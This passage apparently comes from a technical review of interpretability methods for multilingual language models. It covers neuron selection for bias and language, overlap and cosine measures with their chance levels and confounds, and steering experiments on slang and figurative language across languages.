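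The 85% reduction in Llama probably overstates how much of the bias those neurons produce. A model that guesses at random also gets a bias score of 0, because half of its wrong answers will be stereotyped. Llama lost about 10 points of general ability, so some of the drop in bias may come from damage to the model. The researchers also picked the stereotypes where the bias was strongest, and almost any disturbance would tend to lower the score on those. Silencing 500 random neurons would show how large this effect is, but the comparison includes only the original model and the two methods. The reduction in Olmo is smaller but more convincing, because Olmo lost only 1.5 points of general ability.

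The two methods also used different contrasts. The gradient method compared two words in the same sentence, while the entropy method compared stereotypes with Wikipedia sentences. Gamboa and colleagues acknowledge that the Wikipedia sentences differ in style. Some of the neurons selected by the entropy method may respond to everyday remarks about people, whether prejudiced or not. The entropy method might have done better with neutral sentences written in the same style as the stereotypes.

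### Neurons that accompany a behavior and neurons that cause it

A neuron that responds to the word "women" will be active in many sexist sentences, but also in harmless ones, so it may accompany the bias without producing it. Entropy, frequency differences and mean differences all measure correlation with a behaviour. Gradients come closer to measuring causes, but they estimate the effect of one neuron at a time, and the combined effect of hundreds may be different. With any of these four methods, researchers therefore have to change the activations and check how the output changes.

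Liu and colleagues tried both silencing their neurons and doubling the neurons' activations, in a model that its developers had already trained to be less biased. For gender and negative adjectives, silencing reduced the gap by 23% and doubling increased it by 29%. The same changes to random neurons had little effect. Testing both changes gives stronger evidence than silencing alone, because damage to the model could shrink the gap but is less likely to explain why doubling the activations widens it.

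The comparison with random neurons can overturn a result. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) silenced Vietnamese neurons in Llama 2 7B and gave the model a multiple-choice reading test in Vietnamese. Its accuracy was 37% with no neurons silenced, 36% with random neurons silenced and 38% with entropy-selected neurons silenced. Le and Li's own method traces each answer back to the neurons that contributed to it. Silencing the neurons selected this way lowered accuracy to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. But accuracy on an English test also fell, from 46% to 35%, so the model seems to use many of these neurons for English too.

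Tang and colleagues, by contrast, seriously damaged a model's Chinese by silencing neurons selected by entropy. The type of test may explain much of the difference. They asked for full answers in Chinese, whereas a multiple-choice test requires almost no writing. A multiple-choice test could therefore miss neurons that are vital for writing in a language, as well as neurons that make a model's replies courteous.

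Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, checked several popular claims about what models represent, in 17 models from five families. In one test, English appeared to have less machinery of its own than Chinese, mainly because of how the neurons were ranked. The researchers silenced the neurons ranked most important for each language. When they used a gradient-based score, silencing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but silencing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. When they ranked neurons by how much their activation differed between the languages, the expected effect appeared for each language in seven of the nine models tested.

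Steering experiments need their own controls. Wu and colleagues required their Paris direction to make words about Paris more likely relative to words about Tokyo, their Tokyo direction to do the opposite, and random directions to do neither. They also chose the layer and steering strength using some concepts and tested those settings on others. Without this separation, a researcher can try many settings and report the one that happened to work.

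The strength of steering is hard to compare between models. If a researcher adds the raw mean-difference direction, the size of the push depends on the length of that direction and of the stream. In the Qwen3 models, it ranged from 12% to 27% of the stream's length. With raw directions, a fixed layer and a simple measure of success, steering seemed to work better in larger models, but the trend disappeared if the researchers corrected any one of these choices. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend

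new stream = stream + c × length of stream × direction at unit length

At strength c = 0.2, the Paris direction made Llama 3.1 8B put the Eiffel Tower into an everyday story. At 0.35, the model just repeated "Parisian". Pushing too hard could also distort comparisons between languages. If the residual stream vectors for English and Chinese text differ in length, the same raw push could be moderate in English and too strong in Chinese, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the direction doesn't work in Chinese.

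### Confounds in comparing two languages

Comparing languages adds further problems, because the material is never quite the same in both. Researchers often translate their prompts to keep the content equal, but the tone can change. "Hey, quick one" might become an ordinary polite opening in Chinese, making the Chinese "casual" examples less casual than the English ones. Translation can also make two languages look too similar. If the casual prompts are about heaters and the formal ones about contracts, their translations will be too, so the "casual" directions in both languages will include the same difference in topic.

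The instructions can also differ between languages. In Gamboa and colleagues' bias test, the German instructions told the model not to make up an answer, while the English ones only asked for the correct answer. The German wording may have made models more likely to choose "unknown", which lowers the bias score. Llama's original score was lower in German than in English, but Gemma's and Olmo's were higher, so any such effect was not enough to make the German score lower in every model.

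The amount and coverage of the data can also differ between languages. Gamboa and colleagues had 1,526 pairs of sentences in English but only 822 in Chinese. Their 1,000 Filipino pairs covered only gender and sexual orientation, while the other languages covered all seven types of bias. A neuron for religious bias could therefore appear on the English list but had little chance of appearing on the Filipino one, which may have contributed to the low overlap they found between Filipino and the other languages. Kialy and colleagues used 130 slang terms in English but only 18 in Hebrew and 15 in Russian, so a feature that responds to a single common word could rank high more easily in Hebrew or Russian than in English.

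Tokenization causes another imbalance. The English slang terms were nearly always one token, but the Hebrew and Russian ones averaged about 1.9 tokens. Kialy and colleagues counted each token as a separate observation, so a Hebrew word split into two tokens counted twice. The two tokens may also activate different features, because the model has seen only part of the word when it processes the first.

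The writing system may matter even more. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted sentences in Hindi and other languages to the Latin alphabet. Although the words were the same, the entropy method then selected almost entirely different neurons and features, which also had almost nothing in common with those selected for English. Shuffling the words within each sentence changed the selection much less. If a researcher finds different neurons for English and Hindi, the difference may therefore come from the scripts.

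Many studies then use another language model to judge the replies, and such judges can be less reliable in some languages. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) had four models rate texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5. Most of the texts were human-written references, so low scores should have been rare. Translating the judge's instructions into the language of the text raised the average score given by Gemma 3 by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, scores fell by as much as 2.16 points. With a judge like that, steering could appear to fail in Yoruba even if it worked. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that many relied on a single judge and tended to trust it too much. Kialy and colleagues compared their judge's formality scores with human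 ratings in four languages and found a moderate correlation of 0.62, but had no human ratings for the other five.

Researchers can easily mistake vocabulary for style. A feature that responds to the word "dude" would look like a feature for informal language because the word rarely appears in formal text. Kialy and colleagues avoid this by using words with both a slang and a literal sense, such as "fire", but they point out that the two senses still differ in meaning. "That movie was straight fire" is praise, while a sentence about a fire in London is not. If much of the slang in all three languages expresses approval, a shared feature for praise could look like a shared feature for informality.

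## How overlap between languages is measured

Gamboa and colleagues selected 500 neurons linked to prejudice in Llama 3.1 8B using English prompts and 500 using Chinese prompts, and 153 neurons were on both lists. This count alone doesn't show whether the model uses much of the same machinery in the two languages.

### From a count to a percentage

The simplest measure divides the count by the length of the lists, k:

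overlap = neurons on both lists ÷ k = 153 ÷ 500 = 30.6%

This requires lists of equal length, so the researcher has to fix k in advance. But a behavior may involve more neurons in one language than in another. If prejudice depended on 2,000 neurons in English and 300 in Chinese, lists of 500 would omit at least 1,500 relevant neurons for English and include at least 200 irrelevant ones for Chinese.

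Other researchers let the length vary. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, list every neuron whose removal changes a layer's output by at least a set amount. They then compute

overlap(x, y) = |X ∩ Y| ÷ |Y|

Here |X ∩ Y| is the number of neurons on both lists and |Y| is the number on the list for language y. The result depends on which language is y. Tang and colleagues' English list, for example, had only 836 neurons, far fewer than their other lists. If 400 of those neurons were also on a Chinese list of 5,000, the overlap would be 48% of the English list but only 8% of the Chinese one.

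The Jaccard index treats both languages alike. It divides the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one of them:

Jaccard index = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

For the two lists of 500, this is 153 ÷ (500 + 500 − 153) = 153 ÷ 847, or about 0.18. The table compares this case with the invented one.

| Measure | 500 English and 500 Chinese neurons, 153 shared | 836 English and 5,000 Chinese neurons, 400 shared (invented) |
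|---|---|---|
| Share of the English list | 30.6% | 48% |
| Share of the Chinese list | 30.6% | 8% |
| Jaccard index | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The Jaccard index is low whenever one list is much longer than the other. Even if all 836 English neurons were on the Chinese list, it would be only 0.17. Figures from different papers are therefore not comparable until the reader has checked which measure each one uses. For lists of equal length, the conversion is

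Jaccard index = overlap ÷ (2 − overlap)

Some papers instead give the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the index, so that a high number means little overlap.

### How much overlap chance would produce

If every neuron were equally likely to be selected, two lists of length k from a model with N neurons would share k² ÷ N neurons on average. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, or 458,752 in total. Two random lists of 500 would share about 0.5 neurons, and the actual overlap is about 280 times as high.

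This comparison exaggerates how far the overlap exceeds chance, because neurons are not equally likely to be selected. Most of the neurons that Gamboa and colleagues found are in the top two layers, which have only 28,672 neurons between them. If both lists lay entirely in those layers, they would share about 9 neurons by chance. They actually share 153, about 17 times as many. So although most of the neurons on each list are missing from the other, the overlap is far too large to be explained by both lists being concentrated in the same layers.

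Longer lists overlap more by chance. Two random lists that each contain k of a model's N neurons will, on average, share k ÷ N of their members. That share is 0.1% for lists of 500 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, but it is 50% for lists that each contain half of a model's neurons, so a 50% overlap between lists that long would be no evidence of shared machinery.

*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (Mueller, Xia and Linzen, 2022), an early study with a stated chance level, used much shorter lists. The researchers looked for neurons that make a verb agree with its subject in English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. After "The doctor near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "observes" to "observe". The researchers changed one neuron at a time, giving it the activation it would have if the sentence began with "The doctors", and measured how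 far the model's preference moved toward the plural verb. For each language and sentence type, they listed the 30 neurons with the largest effects.

The probability that two random lists of 30 share at least one neuron is

1 − C(N − 30, 30) ÷ C(N, 30)

where C(N, 30) is the number of ways to choose 30 neurons from N. One of the models was multilingual BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. With its 9,984 neurons, the probability is about 0.086. A single shared neuron is therefore weak evidence, since about two in every 25 comparisons would produce one by chance. Two or more shared neurons would be much more convincing, with a probability of about 0.4%. The number 9,984 equals 13 × 768, so each "neuron" here is probably one number in a layer's output and not an MLP neuron.

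Mueller and colleagues found that most overlaps between English and French in multilingual BERT were no larger than expected by chance. In XGLM, which writes text from left to right, the overlap was above chance for every sentence type. But it was far smaller than the overlap between different sentence types within one language, so most of the listed neurons were language-specific.

They also checked whether their neurons had anything to do with grammar. In English, the agreement neurons barely overlapped with the neurons that complete familiar word pairs such as "coaxial cable". This rules out the possibility that the agreement neurons are just a few neurons with a strong effect on every prediction, which the chance formula can't do. Such neurons would appear on every list, so finding them on both the English and the French list would not be evidence about agreement. A similar comparison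 would help with the 153 neurons for prejudice, because neurons in the top two layers are close to the output and may affect the choice between almost any two words.

### Shuffling the labels

A label-permutation test estimates the chance level from the data instead of assuming that all units are equally likely. Kialy and colleagues used one for their slang features, which they had listed separately for English, Hebrew and Russian. To find out how many features would be on all three lists by chance, they

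1. shuffled the slang and literal labels at random within each language,
2. ranked all 131,072 features again using the false labels,
3. counted the features that were in the top 100 for all three languages, and
4. repeated this 10,000 times.

The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce at least as many shared features as the real labels do. Shuffling leaves the activity of every feature unchanged and breaks only its connection with slang.

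The shuffled labels produced an average of 0.74 shared features and never more than 7, fewer than the real labels produced. If all features were equally likely to be selected, the average would be 100³ ÷ 131,072², or about 0.00006. The shuffled average is more than 10,000 times as high, probably because frequently active features have more chances to differ between the two groups by luck. A researcher who used the simple formula could have mistaken one or two shared features for strong evidence.

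The test doesn't show what the shared features respond to. A feature for praise could pass it, because shuffling breaks that feature's connection with slang too. Individual words can cause a similar problem. The English and Hebrew words for "fire" can both be slang for "awesome", so if most of the sentences with these words were slang, a feature for fire itself could be on both lists. Shuffling the labels separately for each word would guard against this, because each word would keep its own proportion of slang sentences.

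The same idea would work for the neurons that Gamboa and colleagues selected using gradients. Swapping the two words in a pair, such as "Women" and "Men", only changes the sign of a neuron's score. So a researcher could save each neuron's score for every prompt, flip the signs for a random half of the prompts in each language and add the scores up again. The test would account for neurons that strongly affect all kinds of word choices, because they could still get high totals by luck after the flips. Reusing the saved scores would also avoid repeating the slow gradient calculation thousands of times.

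### Cut-offs and exclusions

The measured overlap depends partly on where the lists are cut off. With lists of 500, a neuron that ranks 490th in English and 510th in Chinese counts as not shared, although its importance is nearly the same in both. Very short lists can also miss most of the mechanism. Mueller and colleagues compared the top 30 neurons in XGLM, but the effect on simple English sentences was largest when they changed about 4,200 neurons together, or 16.5% of the model's total. The overlap among the rest of those neurons could be higher or lower than among the top 30.

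Kialy and colleagues ranked all features and removed rarely active ones only in a separate analysis. They note that removing those features before ranking would have changed which features counted as shared.

A rule for selecting neurons can also be unintentionally stricter in one language than in another. Zhao and colleagues define a language's neurons as those that are important for every document in that language, so each additional document can remove neurons from the list but can't add any. Their English collection had 180,000 documents and their Chinese one 20,000, so an English neuron had to be important for nine times as many documents. A difference in length between the two lists, and any overlap measure that depends on length, would partly reflect the sizes of the collections.

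Some rules for selecting neurons largely determine how much overlap is found. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, applied two rules to the same models from the Qwen, Gemma and SeaLLMs families, using text in 18 languages. The first rule selected every neuron that was active in all sentences of a language, and the second was the entropy method. Overlap between languages was much higher with the first rule. This is expected, because a neuron that is active in all 18 languages can be selected for all 18 under the first rule, while the entropy method is designed to reject it.

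Even the entropy lists had some surprising overlaps. Indonesian and Malay shared many neurons, as expected for such similar languages, but so did Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili, which are not closely related. Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be more general. All three languages have little training text, so the neurons might respond to unfamiliar words in the Latin alphabet. If so, the overlap would reflect the model's weakness in these languages rather than a shared mechanism.

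In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025) rank neurons by how often they are active and keep the top ones until these account for 90% of all activations. They then exclude neurons that are on every language's list, because they want to study the language-specific ones. Suppose that 100 of the 153 prejudice neurons shared by English and Chinese were also on the lists for all other languages. Excluding them would leave 400 neurons on each of the two lists, with only 53 shared. The Jaccard index would fall from 0.18 to 53 ÷ 747, or 0.07, although the model had not changed. The lower figure can show which languages are most alike in their remaining neurons, but not how much the languages overlap in total.

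Trinley and colleagues compared French texts containing words from other languages with similar texts based on Chinese. In most layers of all three models, the lists for the French-based texts overlapped more. The differences in the Jaccard index were statistically significant but averaged only 0.004 to 0.006 in each model. With enough data, permutation tests, like other significance tests, will detect differences too small to matter for the model's behavior.

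### Sorting neurons for each input

All the measures so far use one list per language, which hides any variation from one input to the next. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, instead translated each input into ten languages and recorded which neurons were active at its last token, just before the model answers. For that input, a neuron is

- all-shared if it is active in all ten languages,
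- partly shared if it is active in two to nine,
- specific if it is active in only one, and
- non-activated if it is active in none.

The proportions of shared and specific neurons varied with the task. In BLOOMZ 7B, a multilingual model, questions about facts activated more neurons that were partly shared or specific, while a test of whether one sentence follows from another activated far more all-shared neurons. A finding about facts may therefore not apply to courtesy. Later training may also affect these proportions, since BLOOMZ, which was further trained to follow instructions, had a higher proportion of all-shared neurons than the original BLOOM.

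Almost no neuron kept the same label for every input in the test on facts. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence against treating a neuron's type as fixed. However, the labels would change often even if the neurons had stable functions. If a neuron were active for 90% of inputs in each language, with the exceptions occurring at random, it would be all-shared across ten languages for only about 35% of inputs (0.9¹⁰) and partly shared for nearly all the others. A neuron also counts as active at 0.01 and inactive at −0.01, so a tiny change in a single language can turn an all-shared neuron into a partly shared one.

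The percentage of partly shared neurons also depends on the number of languages tested, and adding a language can't lower it. A partly shared neuron stays partly shared whether or not it is active in the new language. An all-shared neuron becomes partly shared if it is inactive there, and a specific neuron becomes partly shared if it is active. When Wang and colleagues went from three languages to nine, the percentage rose, and they concluded that more languages encourage more sharing. But the rise would occur without any change in the model. Comparisons of these percentages should therefore use the same set of languages.

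### Cosine similarity

For directions, researchers usually compute the cosine similarity

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. The result is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Chance levels are very low. In a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the size used in Llama 3.1 8B, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Even a cosine of 0.2 is therefore unlikely to arise from random directions, though it could easily come from prompts on the same topics in both languages.

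The cosine doesn't measure the strength of a difference, because it divides by the vectors' lengths. If the difference between casual and formal replies is twice as large in English as in Chinese but points the same way, the cosine is still 1. It would also be 1 if the model's ordinary Chinese replies were much more formal than its English ones, because subtracting one average from another removes the starting point.

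An average over layers can hide low overlap in a few of them. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares sentiment directions for single languages with a multilingual direction in three models. The cosines range from about 0.94 to 0.997, but each is an average over all layers. In a model with 32 layers, an average of 0.94 could come from cosines of 0.99 in 30 layers and 0.20 in the last two, where the model selects its output words. The cosines are also higher if the multilingual direction is based partly on the same languages. For example, if five directions of equal length have a cosine of 0.5 with one another, each has a cosine of about 0.77 with their average.

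### The ceiling from repeated measurements

A cosine of 0.6 between the English and Chinese directions could mean that the directions differ, or that the researcher measured one of them poorly. To find out, the researcher can repeat the whole measurement within one language. If two English runs produce directions with a cosine of only 0.65, a cosine of 0.6 between English and Chinese is close to the highest value one could expect.

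The correction for this noise is

corrected cosine = cosine between A and B ÷ √(repeat cosine of A × repeat cosine of B)

The correction for noise assumes that each measured direction is the sum of a true direction and random noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the noise from each run is almost at right angles to the true directions and to the noise from other runs. If the true direction accounts for a fraction r of a measured direction's squared length, the cosine between two runs in the same language is about r. The measured cosine between languages A and B is then about the true cosine multiplied by √(r_A × r_B), so dividing by that factor corrects for the noise. For example, if the measured cosine between English and Chinese is 0.60, and the cosine between repeated runs is 0.90 for English and 0.64 for Chinese, the corrected cosine is 0.60 ÷ √(0.90 × 0.64), or about 0.79.

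Yoo and colleagues report repeat cosines for their assistant directions of 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. With these values, the correction would raise a cosine between the two languages by only about 8%. But the repeat cosine reflects only errors that vary from run to run. If both Swahili runs use the same poor translations, the two Swahili directions will share the resulting error, and their repeat cosine will be too high.

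The choice of method can affect the measured direction more than random noise does. Yoo and colleagues also computed an assistant direction with the persona-vector method, which used a slightly different contrast. The cosine between the two methods' directions for the same language averaged 0.77 in high-resource languages and 0.60 in low-resource ones. Comparing an English direction from one method with a Chinese direction from the other would therefore be weak evidence about the languages.

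The overlap between lists of neurons also has a ceiling, which a researcher could estimate by splitting the English prompts in half and making a list from each half. If the two English lists shared only 200 of their 500 neurons, an overlap of 153 with the Chinese list would be most of what the method could detect. If they shared 450, the same 153 would point to a real difference between the languages. The formula for cosines doesn't apply to lists, but a researcher can report the English–English and English–Chinese overlaps side by side.

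### Different neurons, same direction

Neuron overlap and cosine similarity can disagree completely, even when both measurements are perfect. An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' fixed vectors v, each multiplied by the neuron's activation. Suppose the stream has only two numbers and the layer has two neurons, with v₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₂ = (0.3, 0.4). Neither neuron is active in formal text. In casual English, only neuron 1 is active, and in casual Chinese, only neuron 2 is:

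casual English: 1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0 × (0.3, 0.4) = (0.6, 0.8)

casual Chinese: 0 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.3, 0.4) = (0.6, 0.8)

The two lists have no neurons in common, so the overlap is 0%. But the layer adds the same vector in both languages, so the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 1.

The lists of neurons can also match completely when the layer adds different vectors in the two languages. Suppose instead that the two neurons add (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that their activations are 3 and 1 in casual English but 1 and 3 in casual Chinese. Both neurons are on both lists, so the overlap is 100%. But the layer adds (3, 1) in English and (1, 3) in Chinese, and the cosine between these vectors is only 0.6.

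Such cases are possible in real models. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons that write to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so many different combinations of activations can produce the same output. Attention layers also write to the stream, and their output contributes to the direction but doesn't appear in any list of MLP neurons. The two measures also often apply to different layers. A direction from layer 16 can't contain anything from neurons in layers 31 and 32, where the model may choose its words separately for each language.

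Whether the mechanism in the first example counts as shared depends on what a developer wants to change. Silencing neuron 1 would make the model's English less casual but leave its Chinese unchanged. Removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the stream after this layer would affect both languages, because the later layers receive the same signal in both.

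## Informal language, figures of speech and sentiment

A model could use separate features to recognize slang in English and Hebrew but one shared direction to make its replies casual, like the two invented neurons that add the same vector. Kialy and colleagues found some evidence that a real model partly works this way. They studied which features respond to slang and how adding those features' directions changes the model's writing.

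Their comparison of slang with literal language matters because most neurons active in one style are active in others too. In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) listed the neurons for "democratic" and "republican" political styles and found that nearly 95% were the same. If opposing styles overlap this much, we would learn little about slang from a list of neurons that are active in slang in two languages.

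### Slang in English, Hebrew and Russian

Kialy and colleagues studied the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers. At each of two layers, they listed the 100 features that most favor a word's slang sense over its literal sense in each of the three languages, then compared the lists.

| Features | Layer 9 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| On all three lists | 9 | 10 |
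| On exactly two lists | 32 | 30 |
| On one list only | 209 | 210 |

At each layer, the lists contain 250 different features, and about 84% of them are on only one list. At layer 20, the overlap is 15% between English and Hebrew, 21% between English and Russian, and 24% between Hebrew and Russian. The shared set is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since shuffling the labels never produced more than 7 shared features.

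The shared features are also overrepresented among the most important ones. At layer 20, they make up a tenth of each language's list but four of the top ten features for English, three for Hebrew and six for Russian. One of them is active on 41% of English slang tokens, 13% of Hebrew ones and 43% of Russian ones, but on no more than 1% of literal tokens in any of the three languages. Some unshared features are far less specific to slang. The third-ranked Hebrew feature, for example, is active on 71% of slang tokens and 57% of literal ones.

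Hebrew and Russian share more features with each other than either shares with English. Kialy and colleagues suggest this may be because both have less training text. The choice of slang words could be another reason. Five words account for 79% of the Hebrew slang and 58% of the Russian, compared with 23% of the English. The Hebrew five and the Russian five both include the word for "bomb", so a feature for figurative uses of "bomb" could easily appear in both languages.

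The researchers also checked whether the shared features point in similar directions. The average cosine between two of them is 0.065 at layer 9 and 0.152 at layer 20, which is 4.3 and 7.8 times the typical size of the cosine between a shared feature and a random one. Even a cosine of 0.152 means an angle of about 81°, so the features point in mostly different directions, although Kialy and colleagues describe them as a coherent "informal register subspace". The comparison with random features is also weak evidence, because features for almost any common topic, such as food, would probably be closer to each other than to random ones. A more informative test would measure how close the shared features are to the slang features found in only one language.

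### Steering in nine languages

To test whether the shared features affect writing, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of all ten at layer 20. They added this average to the stream while the model completed 20 sentence openings, such as "In my opinion, the movie was". Adding it with a positive strength pushes the text toward casual language. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated each completion from 0 (very informal) to 1 (very formal).

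The correlation between strength and formality was −0.51 in English and Russian and −0.40 in Hebrew, the three languages used to find the features. In six other languages, it ranged from −0.33 in Georgian to −0.51 in Japanese, with German, Hindi, Thai and Amharic in between. The average formality rating in these six languages fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most casual.

The wording differed between languages. With the same casual setting, the film was "so good" in English, but крутым ("awesome") or бомба ("a blast") in Russian. The direction seems to make casual wording more likely, with later parts of the model determining the specific words. It apparently doesn't contain particular English words that the model then translates.

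Kialy and colleagues tested whether a strong push made the text worse in some general way that the judge mistook for informality. In English and German, they pushed five sets of ten random features, and the average rating stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 at every strength. With the shared features at the same strengths, the rating fell from 0.62 to 0.17 in English and from 0.66 to 0.21 in German. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation in those two languages. They did not run this control in the other seven languages.

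Some of the apparent effect in other languages could come from English. About 10% of all completions switched out of the intended language, usually into English and more often at casual settings. If a Georgian sentence continued in casual English, the judge would still rate it as informal, and the correlations include every completion. Switching can't explain much of the result in Hebrew, Russian or Japanese, where more than 95% of completions stayed in the right language. In the other languages, that share was lower but always above 80%.

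The judge was also less reliable in some languages. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.80 in German and 0.77 in English, but only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. Random errors in its ratings weaken their measured correlation with steering strength, so the low value for Georgian doesn't necessarily mean that steering worked less well there.

The direction may partly represent enthusiasm, which is harder to rule out. Most of the prompts invite an opinion, and the casual completions quoted in the paper are full of praise. The features also raise the scores of words such as "dope", "awesome" and "coolest". Kialy and colleagues rated the completions for formality but not for sentiment. Prompts that call for a casual complaint would help separate informality from enthusiasm.

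### How language-specific features can produce a shared style

Few features are shared, but their combined direction works in nine languages. This may be because the lists and the steering test measure different things. Kialy and colleagues chose features by their activations, but in the steering test they added the features' directions whether or not the features would have been active. A feature can therefore activate only in certain languages but have a direction that works in every language.

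Feature 115163 seems to be related to English slang, although the rule for making the lists misses this. In Hebrew and Russian, the feature is active much more often in slang than in literal language, but in English it is active equally often in both. However, its direction raises the scores of the English words "stuff", "stupid", "crazy" and "gonna".

Kialy and colleagues steered English using only features that ranked in the top 20 for both Hebrew and Russian but not for English. By this definition, the set includes feature 115163. The correlation between steering strength and formality at layer 20 was −0.72, and similar tests gave −0.77 for Hebrew and Russian. These correlations are stronger than those for the ten shared features, but they may not be comparable, because a correlation depends on the range of strengths tested. With the shared features, the English correlation changed from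 −0.51 to −0.79 when the researchers used only three widely spaced strengths. Some of the features may also rank between 21st and 100th in the language they were used to steer, in which case they could belong to the shared set.

Even so, the test suggests a plausible account of how models handle slang across languages. A model has to learn separately that "sick" can be praise in English and that "bomb" can be praise in Russian, so many of the features involved in recognizing slang will be language-specific. But in every language, slang suggests that the conversation is casual and that a casual reply is probably appropriate. The language-specific features could all contribute to a common direction that carries this information. Later layers would then combine it with the language of the conversation to produce suitable words.

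Adding the common direction by hand skips the first step, which would explain why steering works in Georgian even though the researchers never looked for features that recognize Georgian slang. This account also fits the broader picture of language-specific layers around shared middle layers. But nobody has traced the connections, so the circuit remains a hypothesis. Kialy and colleagues propose tracing them as a next step.

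### How universal is the shared core?

The word "universal" in the paper's title overstates the evidence, because all the results come from one model with about 9 billion parameters and from the two layers where the researchers had seen substantial activity. Steering worked somewhat better at layer 9, with correlations of −0.62 to −0.64 in the source languages, even though the shared features are less similar there. So the similarity of the features doesn't predict how well they control style.

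Three source languages are also few, and adding more could reduce but not increase the number of features on every list. Andrylie and colleagues compared 15 languages in Llama 3.2 1B and found that language-specific features and those shared by two to eight languages were mostly in the middle to late layers, while features shared by nine or more were mostly in the early to middle layers. These were very frequently active features, not slang features in particular, but the results show that features shared by a few languages can be in different layers from those shared by most. The steering results in six more languages are better evidence for a widely shared direction than the feature counts are.

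Slang is only one form of informality. A letter to a landlord can be casual without slang if it uses short sentences or contractions, or leaves out the greeting. Steering changed the overall formality rating, so the direction covers more than single slang words. But the rating is a single number from 0 to 1, so it cannot show whether steering changes all of these features or mainly the vocabulary.

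### Metaphor, idiom, irony and sarcasm

Figures of speech are a harder test of whether languages share the same machinery, since many idioms make no sense when translated word for word. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested four models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families in English, Chinese, Bengali, Spanish, Italian and German. For each figure of speech in each language, they computed a direction by subtracting a model's mean activation on plain image captions from its mean activation on figurative examples.

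They then gave the model a new caption, told it to continue the sentence, and added a direction from another language while it read the prompt. In one example, an English caption described a house with a plush chair and a view of the kitchen. Without steering, Qwen3-8B's continuation described large windows and sleek countertops. With the German metaphor direction added, it described the kitchen as the "heart of the home".

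Another language model judged whether each continuation contained the intended figure of speech. The table gives the average rates over all pairs of languages and all four models.

| Figure of speech | Comparisons | No steering | Direction from another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | 120 | 32.2% | 49.4% |
| Idiom | 120 | 5.8% | 11.4% |
| Irony | 120 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Sarcasm | 48 | 1.3% | 2.3% |
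| All | 408 | 12.1% | 20.4% |

The increase was statistically significant in 233 of the 408 comparisons, and six comparisons showed a significant decrease. Metaphor accounts for about 60% of the total gain, while sarcasm hardly changed. The evidence for shared machinery is therefore much stronger for metaphor than for sarcasm. But the sarcasm directions also had little effect in their own languages, so their weak effect in other languages is not evidence that sarcasm is language-specific.

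The push was very strong, with a length equal to the typical length of the stream. Wu and colleagues found that a push about a third as long could make a model repeat itself. Liu and colleagues added theirs only to the prompt's tokens, which may have limited the damage. Still, the share of Qwen3-8B's continuations that the judge rated mostly incoherent or worse rose from 1.5% to 20.9%. If only reasonably coherent continuations count as successes, the rate of figurative language still rose from 8.5% to 17.9%.

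Some languages responded much less than others. In Qwen3-8B, the Bengali directions raised the rate in other languages by an average of 18.9 percentage points, but directions from other languages had no effect on Bengali. A likely reason is that the model is weak at writing Bengali. When Liu and colleagues explicitly asked for a figure of speech in Bengali, Qwen3-8B produced one only 20.8% of the time, compared with 61.1% for Ministral, which also responded better to steering in Bengali. A model may therefore represent metaphor similarly in two languages but be able to write good ones in only one.

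### The average of other languages' directions

Liu and colleagues then split each language's direction into a shared part and a remainder. For English metaphor, for example, they averaged the metaphor directions from the other five languages. They took the English direction and removed the part that points along this average:

remainder = English direction − (English direction · average) × average

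Here all directions have unit length, and the researchers scaled the remainder back to unit length before using it.

The average of the other languages' directions worked at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language. For individual figures of speech, the average was better in 42 cases, equal in 4 and worse in 42. It is therefore about as good as a language's own direction, even though it contains no examples from that language.

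One reason may be that averaging the five directions partly cancels their errors. Each language's examples came from different datasets, with their own topics and kinds of text, and a direction from one dataset will reflect some of these peculiarities. The average could then work as well as a language's own direction even if that direction includes something useful that is specific to the language.

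The remainder did worse than the full direction in all 24 cases, as expected if the shared part produces much of the effect, but it sometimes still worked. For Italian metaphor in Qwen3-8B, the full direction raised the rate by 55.8 points, the remainder by 48.0 and the average of the other languages by 27.8, so the part specific to Italian, or to the Italian dataset, had more effect than the shared part. For English metaphor in the same model, the average raised the rate by 53.8 points, while the remainder lowered it by 7.6.

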